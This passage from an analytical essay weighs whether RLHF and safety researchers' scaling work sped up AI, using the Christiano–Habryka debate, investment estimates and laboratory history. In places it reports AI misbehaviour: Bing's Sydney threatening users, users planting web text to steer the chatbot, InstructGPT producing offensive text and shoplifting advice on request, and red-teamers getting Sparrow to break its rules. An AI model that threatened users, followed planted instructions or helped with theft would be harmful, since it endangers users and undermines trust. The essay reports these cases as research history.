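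In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, by contrast, reinforcement learning caused some of the largest losses. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, models that were more likely to solve a problem in several attempts before reinforcement learning also tended to do better after it, much as *GPT-Fathom* would suggest. But the paper also found that whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities or adds new ones depends on the rest of the training. These results help separate the stages of modern training, but because they are about mathematics, they do not measure how much human preferences improve a chatbot.

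### Keeping a chatbot presentable

One reader of Christiano's defense suggested that RLHF may have mattered more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones. The reader argued that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on how well they can prevent unwanted behavior, because a chatbot that praises Hitler can end the project, while one that gives slightly duller advice loses only a few customers.

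Habryka thought Microsoft had unintentionally tested how much RLHF mattered when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Habryka believed Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. He called the result economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

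The claim that Sydney had no RLHF began as a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. Habryka acknowledged that it was a guess and made his conclusion conditional on its being right. By 2026 Ngo was stating it as fact in *What just happened?*, without citing a source. Neither quotes Microsoft or OpenAI on the point, so it should be treated as an outsider's inference.

If the guess is right, Sydney is useful evidence against relying on the base model. Microsoft said in March 2023 that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, which was stronger than the model behind ChatGPT, but this did not keep Sydney under control. Sydney may also have been a poor example of supervised fine-tuning, though. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which had been through RLHF. The participant thought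 Microsoft had used worse training data than it could have.

Habryka found this plausible but remained somewhat skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training and no RLHF, Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT. Branwen noted that Sydney's ability to search the web complicated the comparison. Some users put text online for it to find, to steer its behavior, and ChatGPT had no such weakness at the time. Microsoft's first remedy, simpler than any new training, was to limit conversations to five turns, because Sydney tended to go wrong in long ones.

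The InstructGPT experiments give more controlled but narrower evidence on this issue. Ouyang and colleagues had models continue passages from a collection that tends to provoke offensive text, then scored the continuations automatically for toxicity. When the prompt asked for respectful language, GPT-3 scored 0.233, the supervised model 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196, so supervised fine-tuning had already achieved nearly all of the reduction. But labelers liked the supervised model's continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or garbled.

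When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, GPT-3 scored 0.285 and InstructGPT scored 0.400. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first, and it complied with the request. It also gave advice on shoplifting to a user who asked how to steal from a grocery store, while GPT-3 just continued with a list of similar questions. RLHF made the model easier to control, but that makes it safer to sell only if the developer also rewards it for refusing such requests. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse them, but the InstructGPT experiments cannot show how well supervised examples alone would have taught it to do so.

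### Chat behavior from a few examples

Researchers soon found that a strong base model needs little further training to behave like an assistant. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, using supervised learning with no reward model or reinforcement learning. People rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, 65% of the time. Against GPT-4 the figure was 43%.

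*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method that requires no training. It places a short instruction and three sample exchanges before each question. In the paper's tests, some base models prompted this way matched or outperformed versions that their developers had fine-tuned, in one case with RLHF.

Both results favor Christiano's view that chat behavior has several possible sources, but they are limited evidence about 2022. LIMA's figures count ties as successes, and its base model was trained on several times as much text as GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues also warned that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky attempt or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Another AI model did most of the judging for URIAL, and the confident, well-organized style that URIAL's sample exchanges teach can sway such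 judges.

The researchers also had the advantage of selecting their 1,000 excellent answers after ChatGPT had shown which kinds of answers people enjoy. But Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, had already used a long prompt of sample conversations to make a base model act as an assistant, so OpenAI could have built some sort of chatbot without RLHF. It is harder to say whether that chatbot would have stayed helpful and inoffensive with millions of strangers trying to break it.

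### The free chat window

Christiano thought the most important differences between ChatGPT and earlier models were in how people encountered them. OpenAI had designed the API for software developers, whereas members of the public could talk to ChatGPT directly and try it much more easily. He also thought most people had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 had been, so they discovered several years of improvement at once. He thought they would have noticed before long anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

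Other defenders add that OpenAI had already been selling a GPT-3.5 model that followed instructions, and it had caused far less excitement. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chat interface, because the model customers had been using for months, text-davinci-002, was trained without reinforcement learning. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was trained with it, only days before ChatGPT. The public therefore got a free chat window and a GPT-3.5 model trained with full RLHF at nearly the same time.

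Some people who had used both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT noticed differences beyond the interface. One had run small tests of whether text-davinci-002 could pass for a person in conversation and found it unimpressive. He tried ChatGPT the day it came out and quickly felt it was much better at dialogue, though he admitted he might have written poor prompts for the older model. Another thought ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer. A third replied that this probably had nothing to do with RLHF, because an informal experiment suggested that ChatGPT could take in about 8,000 tokens of text at a time. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that text-davinci-002 in a free chat window would have been a somewhat worse product, though perhaps still a very popular one.

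The effects of the interface and the training are also hard to separate, because RLHF may have contributed to ChatGPT's success partly by making OpenAI comfortable with releasing a chatbot to the public. A company is more willing to do that if it expects the chatbot to behave well. Microsoft's release of Sydney, its Bing chatbot, suggests that good behavior was not strictly necessary, but Microsoft announced it about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, when the company had much more reason to hurry.

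## Whether others would have done it anyway, and how much time it cost

RLHF's effect on the pace of AI also depends on how soon others would have developed it, or something as good. Christiano thinks they would have done so once it mattered commercially. Habryka doubts this. He argued that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF in what he took to be the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic, which had set it up, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument, but the stronger base model behind ChatGPT had existed for less than a year, which favors Christiano's view.

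### Who else was training on human judgments

The basic idea is older than OpenAI. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) taught a program to play Tetris from a person's approval and disapproval. By 2019, the year of OpenAI's first results with text, academics were applying similar methods to language. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Natasha Jaques, then at MIT, led a project that trained chatbots on signs that people were enjoying the conversation. Ziegler and colleagues cited her work as a source for their drift penalty.

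All of this was ordinary academic research from outside the small community worried about powerful AI, so RLHF would very likely have been discovered without that community. But these groups worked with small models and small sets of ratings, so their work doesn't show who would have paid to develop RLHF on a commercial scale.

Google had the money and the models. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of chatbots ten months before ChatGPT came out. The largest had 137 billion parameters and took slightly more computation to train than GPT-3. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other workers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Google also collected safety labels, then trained the model to predict all these labels so that it could write several replies, discard the unsafe ones and return the best of the rest.

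This is close to the method that worked best for WebGPT, which also chose among many answers without reinforcement learning. Google had therefore developed a partial substitute for RLHF on its own. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that their safety work could be understood, at a high level, as "a process for AI value alignment".

DeepMind went further with Sparrow, a chatbot trained with full RLHF and presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). People picked the best of several replies, and in separate conversations they tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 rules, such as not making threatening statements. They succeeded in 8% of attempts. People also preferred Sparrow to versions that relied on prompting, ranking or supervised fine-tuning alone.

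Sparrow appeared in September 2022, so Habryka was wrong that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI. But the last author of the Sparrow paper was Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language project before he moved to DeepMind. The same pattern holds for the other leading chatbots of 2022:

| Chatbot | Developer | How it used human judgments | Link to OpenAI's preference research |
|---|---|---|---|
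| LaMDA | Google | Filtering and ranking replies | None apparent |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Ratings of single replies and suggested corrections | None apparent |
| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning | Founders came from OpenAI |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | Reinforcement learning | Irving |

Habryka's broader point therefore still holds. Before ChatGPT, only developers with people from OpenAI's early team used reinforcement learning for their chatbots, and the rest used something simpler.

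Laboratories without those links caught up quickly once they wanted to. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described how Meta had trained a chat model with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. Meta could follow the papers that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, so its speed is better evidence of how easy RLHF was to copy than of how soon Meta would have invented it.

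### What John Schulman's team would have built

Christiano's main candidate for who would have done the work otherwise was the team that built ChatGPT. Its leader, John Schulman, specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have done so anyway and then built RLHF or something equally good.

Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman also cared about safety. He guessed that Schulman would have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted it, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman co-wrote the 2016 safety agenda with five others, so Habryka is right that he was not an independent outsider. But Habryka and Christiano are both guessing about whether an argument would have stopped him.

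In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him, and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. He said many people were already thinking about chat, and mentioned LaMDA and Meena, an earlier Google chatbot. His own interest in chat came from WebGPT. People who ask a question usually want to ask another, so it was clear to him that the next version should hold a conversation.

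These are a product developer's reasons, and they would have applied even if no one had been concerned about safety. But WebGPT was trained on human comparisons, using methods that OpenAI's earlier preference team had developed. Schulman's account makes it likely that OpenAI would have built a chat assistant anyway, but it gives less evidence about how long his team would have needed to make it good.

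The delay can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's history. After Irving started his larger language team, the method took two to three years to be ready for products. If Schulman's team had started from nothing when GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and worked at the same pace, it would have had the method between mid-2022 and mid-2023. If turning it into a product then took a few months, ChatGPT might have come out on time or up to about a year late. Better base models would probably have sped up the work.

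A simpler method could have shortened any delay. Patel asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made "something decently close", but not by training once on answers written by people, because a model has trouble imitating text unlike its own. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model trained on the corrections, which he thought would have been "non-trivial". His answer supports Christiano's view that a substitute existed, but also Habryka's view that it would not have been easy.

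Christiano also expected human comparisons to become less necessary as models improved. A strong enough model can predict without special training which of two answers people would prefer, so a developer who started late could have used its predictions and collected far fewer human judgments.

According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training its own chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, but Amodei decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei repeated this account in an interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, saying that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race and not having enough time to make such systems safe.

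The AI boom could have started with Claude instead of ChatGPT. But Claude is only weak evidence that RLHF was replaceable, because Anthropic came out of OpenAI. Concern for safety delayed Claude's release, though perhaps without the intended result. One participant in a later online discussion gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about Claude.

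### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned how much total investment Habryka thought there was. Habryka estimated total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.

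He reached the $10 billion figure by asking how much of this could be influenced. He thought investment could easily be 50% higher or lower from one year to the next, and that about half of that variation depended on whether new products succeeded. That meant $50 billion to $125 billion depended on new products, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. He thought this was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product in years.

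Christiano worried that people who reason this way end up explaining far more investment than there is, because they could make an equally good case for GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest, or Google's decision not to build larger language models aggressively. But he also noted, in Habryka's favor, that independent causes partly cancel out, so the squares of their effects add up rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes of $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100².

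The two then agreed on the share and disagreed about the time:

| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Weight given to each extra dollar | 1 | 3–5 |
| Time gained from the investment | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks (implied) |
| Time gained from ChatGPT overall | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano thought the investment would shift AI timelines by less than a week if it lasted only one year. His overall figure is for the case where OpenAI simply did not release ChatGPT.

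The weight causes most of the gap. Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly toward more general AI, while a lot of ordinary AI investment goes to applications that do little to bring general AI closer. At the middle of each range, his weight of 4 turns 1.5 weeks into 6. His total of about 12 weeks also allows for further investment that the first $10 billion attracts, and for a small chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race between companies. He said he was hugely uncertain about the weight.

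A reader objected that the total was too high. If four large technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, and each new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would have had to hire about 55,000 people. The reader guessed that the major companies together spent $50 billion.

Later figures support the reader. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* put worldwide corporate investment in AI at about $189 billion in 2023, including mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns a company. Private investment in AI companies was about $96 billion. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar material) received about $25 billion of that, up from about $3 billion in 2022. These totals exclude companies' spending on their own research, for which the reader's $50 billion can serve as a rough figure.

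Christiano's conversion works out at a little over 0.4 weeks for each extra 1% of investment. Applying it to the smaller totals gives:

| What counts as AI investment in 2023 | Total | $10 billion as a share | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's estimate | $200–500 billion | 2–5% | 1–2 weeks |
| Private investment plus $50 billion inside large companies | $146 billion | 7% | About 3 weeks |
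| Generative AI investment plus the same $50 billion | $75 billion | 13% | About 6 weeks |
| Generative AI investment alone | $25 billion | 40% | About 17 weeks |

None of these rows uses Habryka's weight. The last two results already make the same correction by leaving out money that does little for general AI, so multiplying them by 3 to 5 as well would count that correction twice.

The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because it leaves out Google's and Microsoft's own research and because companies that suddenly spend 40% more cannot immediately buy 40% more chips or hire 40% more experienced researchers. Three to six weeks seems more reasonable if the $10 billion figure is right. That figure may be too low, since investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion in 2023. But total corporate investment in AI fell by about a fifth that year, so much of the new money may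 have moved from other kinds of AI.

All of these estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited at least half of its success to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share of three to six weeks about one and a half to three weeks, or more. That share would be smaller if another team would soon have supplied an equally good method. Christiano thought training on good example dialogues would have had nearly the same effect, in which case RLHF accounts for very little of the time. Most of their disagreement about investment falls between a few days and a few weeks.

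Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top 10. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The percentage and the number of days are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days.

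He said that in some sense this was a big acceleration. His estimate also covers only one person's work. If 100 people each brought powerful AI four days closer, they brought it more than a year closer in total.

### The boom that followed

The sums involved have since grown much larger. By February 2023, Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing under a $10 billion deal (MIT Technology Review, *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*, 2023). In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft,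 Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

Most of this money would probably have arrived without ChatGPT, only later, so ChatGPT could have had a very large effect on spending while speeding up AI by only a few weeks. Spending that grows by 77% a year grows by about 4.5% in four weeks. If ChatGPT moved the whole boom forward by four weeks, the top of Christiano's range, it would be responsible for about $31 billion of the planned spending in 2026.

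The Microsoft deal shows how hard it is to assign credit. It followed ChatGPT's launch by less than two months, but OpenAI had more than ChatGPT to offer. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and that its early versions, though unreliable, had excited everyone who saw them. Christiano thought GPT-4, the programming model Codex and the image generator DALL-E were all major parts of OpenAI's value.

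OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If that release would have made the public aware of the progress and started the boom without ChatGPT, then releasing ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most about 15 weeks. This limit does not apply to the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too, and without it might have released both products later or in a worse state.

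### More competitors and an earlier alarm

Habryka worried less about the weeks lost than about Google and Microsoft joining the race. He expected them to be less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and thought regulation would be much harder once companies of that size had committed to AI.

ChatGPT did make large companies willing to spend more. The journalist Karen Hao reports that GPT-3 had already convinced researchers at Google and Meta to ask for more resources, but that their leaders mostly held back until ChatGPT came out. Google's management then treated ChatGPT's release as an emergency. Hao writes that Chinese technology companies also made large language models a priority only after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for them. This is the best evidence that a successful product persuaded company leaders when research papers had not. But a public release of Claude or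 GPT-4 might have had the same effect.

One reader questioned whether big companies would make regulation harder. Such companies may welcome expensive rules that they can afford to follow but that would hurt smaller competitors. The reader also thought a run of startling AI products could make ordinary people more concerned, and more willing to take seriously the possibility of AI that surpasses humans.

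Christiano thought an earlier public reaction to AI was plausibly good. He also thought that losing time in the early years did little harm, because few people were doing anything to reduce the risks from AI in 2018. Moving the public reaction forward by a week would shorten that slow early period by a week, and afterward many more people would be working on the problem.

There is some evidence for this. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023 Amodei told US senators that AI systems capable of large-scale destruction could exist as early as 2025. That November, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. Both events would probably have attracted less attention a year earlier.

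Whether the earlier alarm helped depends on how much sooner it came and how much closer ChatGPT brought dangerous AI. Suppose ChatGPT alerted governments 15 weeks sooner than GPT-4 would have. If it also brought dangerous AI closer by one to four weeks, as Christiano estimated, governments gained 11 to 14 weeks to prepare. With Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, they gained seven weeks at most and may have lost one.

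Those weeks are useful only if governments and companies act during them. When Perrigo wrote about Anthropic in 2024, the leading AI companies' safety commitments were all voluntary. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization in London, told him that voluntary commitments could easily give way to the profit motive, and that it was up to governments to back them with regulation.

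## Whether safety arguments drove the building of larger language models

In the discussion of his defense of RLHF, Christiano wrote that the big argument for a negative effect came from safety-motivated people helping to train language models. He thought this was a stronger example than RLHF of safety research speeding up AI. Building language models and developing RLHF went together because researchers who wanted to train models on human feedback needed models good enough to learn from it. Amodei was central to both. According to his website, he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF.

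### Why human feedback calls for a stronger model

Preference training works by picking out the better things a model already does, so the model has to do them at least occasionally. Suppose labelers choose the best of four summaries of an article. If one in five of the model's summaries is good, at least one of the four will be good about 59% of the time. If only one in 10,000 is good, about one set in 2,500 will include a good summary. In the other sets, labelers choose among bad summaries, and the reward model learns little about good ones.

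The reward model must also be capable. To predict that people will reject a summary with a wrong date, it must be able to detect the wrong date. OpenAI's 2017 prototype may have failed because its reward model lacked this kind of ability.

More ambitious methods need more capable models. In debate, for example, the models have to argue well enough that hearing both sides helps the judge. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he later thought he had been wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers who follow this program will therefore keep finding reasons to want a larger model, and those reasons can be sincere.

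### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

The best evidence that OpenAI reasoned this way comes from 2019, before anyone had built a successful product with RLHF. Amodei told Karen Hao, who published the remark years later in her book *Empire of AI*, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with." The model had to be strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. In Hao's account, Amodei found GPT-1 too limited for this and began working with Radford, who had led its development. Radford collected a larger dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

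Two participants later gave similar accounts. In *Building Anthropic*, a video of Anthropic's founders in conversation, Amodei said that the models had not been smart enough for RLHF and that this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". In a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in Ngo's *What just happened?*, Irving told Mallaby that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Both men spoke after RLHF had become famous, but Amodei's 2019 remark makes it unlikely that they invented the reason afterward.

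"The whole reason" is still too strong. In the same video, Olah recalled that Amodei's safety team had also taken up scaling to forecast AI trends, so that other people would take the team and its concerns seriously, and Amodei agreed. Amodei also told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had believed more firmly than most people there that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that they would need something besides scale. Human feedback could be part of what else they needed. The belief about computing power is a reason to build larger models even for someone with no interest in safety.

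To forecast AI progress, researchers measure how performance grows with size, which requires training models of many sizes. If they publish a finding that larger models reliably do better, they also show every competitor what to build. OpenAI published its paper on scaling laws in January 2020. Ngo says the paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible, though he has withdrawn his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold it back.

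### The jump to GPT-3

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the need for human feedback does not explain a jump of that size. OpenAI's preference experiments on summaries succeeded with models far smaller than GPT-3. But OpenAI planned GPT-3 before it had the best of those results, and nobody knew how large a model the debate method would need.

Hao reports a different safety argument for GPT-3. OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a larger model could make the danger worse. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. A long lead would give it time to make the model safe before a less careful competitor caught up. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues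 doubted that this would work, and others thought a gradual increase would be more scientific and predictable. OpenAI's other leaders supported him, but Hao gives them different motives:

| Leader | Reason for wanting a much larger model |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | To lengthen OpenAI's lead |
| Ilya Sutskever | To test his hypothesis about scaling transformers |
| Greg Brockman | To raise the company's profile |
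| Sam Altman | To take the biggest swing possible |

OpenAI would have had a strong commercial reason to keep building larger language models even if its safety team had lost interest. While Microsoft was considering its first investment in OpenAI, Bill Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing system and robotic hand. He wanted an assistant that could read books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions about them. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which Hao says won him over just enough for the $1 billion deal to go through.

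Ngo adds that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. This is hearsay, since Ngo presents it as his understanding and joined OpenAI in 2021, after Amodei had left.

The argument for a lead also depended on OpenAI holding back once it was ahead. In June 2020, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers through its API. It may have gained some time to work on safety in private, but it had also shown its competitors what larger models could do.

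Accounts conflict on whether Christiano supported scaling. Mallaby says Christiano, Amodei and Irving favored the aggressive scaling that set off a "destabilizing AI race". According to *What just happened?*, Mallaby was referring to GPT-2, and Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling it up. Ngo also understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. This account is second-hand, and Christiano has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is consistent with his earlier writing, which argued against the view that nobody could do useful alignment work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Ngo thinks Amodei's and Irving's case for scaling resembled that view.

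Ngo still holds Christiano partly responsible, because he never publicly criticized OpenAI while working there, and people counted his reputation for careful thought in favor of its strategy. But if Christiano did object, then someone could work on human feedback at OpenAI without accepting that safety required larger models.

### Irving, Gopher and Sparrow

DeepMind took a different approach. Ngo, who worked there at the time, says that the few people thinking seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents acting in virtual worlds. One secretive team was developing a huge game world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by repeating parts of evolution, such as hunting and eating each other. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience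 of the world the words describe.

Irving joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019 and circulated "Language Is Enough", a memo he had written at OpenAI. In it, he answered objections like Hassabis's by arguing that the people who wrote the text had experience of the world, and that their writing captured much of what they had learned. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival tipped the balance. Irving knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times as large as GPT-2, but he could not tell his new colleagues. Hao gives more weight to the launch of GPT-3, which she says convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language.

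In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others then took over the scaling, and Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo considers Sparrow important to the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

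A safety researcher thus helped bring the large-model approach from one leading laboratory to another, but this doesn't show that safety arguments persuaded DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, the memo was about what a machine can learn from text, and Irving told his colleagues that they were already in a race and needed to do better. Both points would appeal even to a laboratory with no interest in safety. Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that good safety research needed larger models, but he doesn't say who they were or how much influence they had.

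Irving later left to join the British government's AI Security Institute. In a statement explaining the move, he wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for accepting this tradeoff were often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Whether safety research needs the largest models

Amodei defended the approach to Hao in general terms. Nobody knew what AGI would look like, he said, so OpenAI looked for systems that presented some of the same opportunities and difficulties, and hoped that handling them well would prepare it for "the bigger leagues". This is close to the reasoning of the 2016 agenda, except that researchers in 2016 planned to practice on existing systems, while OpenAI was also building the systems it wanted to practice on.

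Hao objects that this makes sense only if AGI is coming anyway. If it is not, building ever more powerful systems to prepare for it may create the danger the preparation was meant to address.

Anthropic made the case for working with capable models in its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in 2021. The paper describes most alignment research as speculative, limited to very specialized systems, or concerned with one part of the problem. It argues that researchers who can address a problem directly need "a good excuse for not doing so". According to the paper, the lack of general and highly capable AI systems to study used to be such an excuse, but large language models had removed it. The experiments also gave a practical reason to work with larger models, because simple measures, such as a carefully written prompt, helped more as the models grew.

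This is a good argument for studying existing large models but a weaker one for building bigger ones. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and could no longer experiment inside its models, so they trained their own. The largest in the paper had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3, which suggests researchers could do this kind of work without training the largest model in the world.

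Christiano would rather have waited for others to build the larger models. His mistake about debate fits the view of Amodei's side that some questions could not be studied on small models. But Christiano also said that most of the work meant to follow RLHF had not gone well even with GPT-3. If he is right, building GPT-3 early helped that research less than supporters of the decision had hoped.

Waiting also has a drawback, because whoever builds the models may not let safety researchers look inside them. Safety researchers at OpenAI could examine the network that produced GPT-3's answers, while customers using the API could only read the answers. This access is a reason to work at a company with large models, but a researcher can take such a job without pushing for larger ones.

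### Language models as a safer route

Another defense is that language models are safer than the game-playing agents that might have led to AGI instead. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated world may become very capable without acquiring any human concepts. If it develops a dangerous plan, that plan may not be in words people could read. A language model starts by learning from human writing, so it picks up a lot about what people value and can explain itself in their language.

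At least some of the people involved thought that building language models could help safety. In Anthropic's video, one founder recalled a common worry that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people. The founder said language models were exciting because they would have to absorb this kind of unstated knowledge. Ngo remembers people at DeepMind making a similar argument and concluding that speeding up language models would be good for safety, though he does not recall who started it.

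Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who replied to Ngo, thinks the argument has held up well. Current systems usually don't cause the havoc they could. They write out a rough account of their thinking, which developers can monitor, and they are useful for tasks that a computer cannot grade, such as investigating another AI system's behavior. Marks believes all this is probably due in large part to building AI from language models.

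Ngo replies that language models turned out to be a crucial bottleneck, so speeding up their development directly advanced capabilities. He also doubts that the argument was sincere. He says that someone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, yet safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added RLHF.

His second point is weaker than it looks, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022. The more they add, the less a system's behavior may depend on the human writing it was first trained on. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was brief compared with GPT-3's original training, and the drift penalty kept the model close to where it started, so a person could reasonably consider it safer than an agent trained from nothing by trial and error.

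Ngo's first point is harder to answer. If game-playing agents were close to reaching AGI, moving the field to language models may have avoided a serious danger. If they were decades away or would never have reached it, the move replaced a distant danger with a nearer one. Ngo thinks nothing ever came of Gaia, and that failure slightly favors the second possibility.

### How soon others would have built them

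OpenAI was not the only developer making language models larger:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

In the year after GPT-2, the size of the largest language model grew about elevenfold. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around January 2021, so OpenAI got there about eight months early. This estimate is crude because parameter count is only one measure of a model, and because OpenAI had itself helped to set that pace. Nvidia's model, for example, used much the same design as GPT-2.

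Hao thinks the delay would have been much longer. She argues that only OpenAI had the combination of money, ideology and ambition to scale up as far as it did. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without saying clearly what it was for. Ngo disagrees that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because computing keeps getting cheaper. But waiting for cheaper computing alone could take a long time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $8 million today will take six years to fall to $1 million.

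One of Ngo's readers thought safety researchers as a whole had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, and it covers more than the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Getting GPT-3 eight months early would bring powerful AI less than eight months closer if developers later had to wait for chips or money. But if safety researchers were responsible for only a quarter of those eight months, and half of that gain lasted, they brought powerful AI about a month closer by scaling up language models.

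## What safety research gained from preference learning

Christiano and other defenders expected RLHF to help safety research in two ways. It would be a first step toward supervising work that people cannot judge unaided, and it would give researchers real failures to study. Experiments since 2020 provide evidence on both expectations.

### Books, critiques and weak supervisors

OpenAI's preference team turned to books after its work on Reddit posts. Few labelers can spend days reading a novel to judge one summary, so Wu, Ouyang and colleagues split the task into small steps in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarized short stretches of a book, then summarized batches of those summaries, until only one was left. During training, labelers judged one step at a time and never had to read the whole book.

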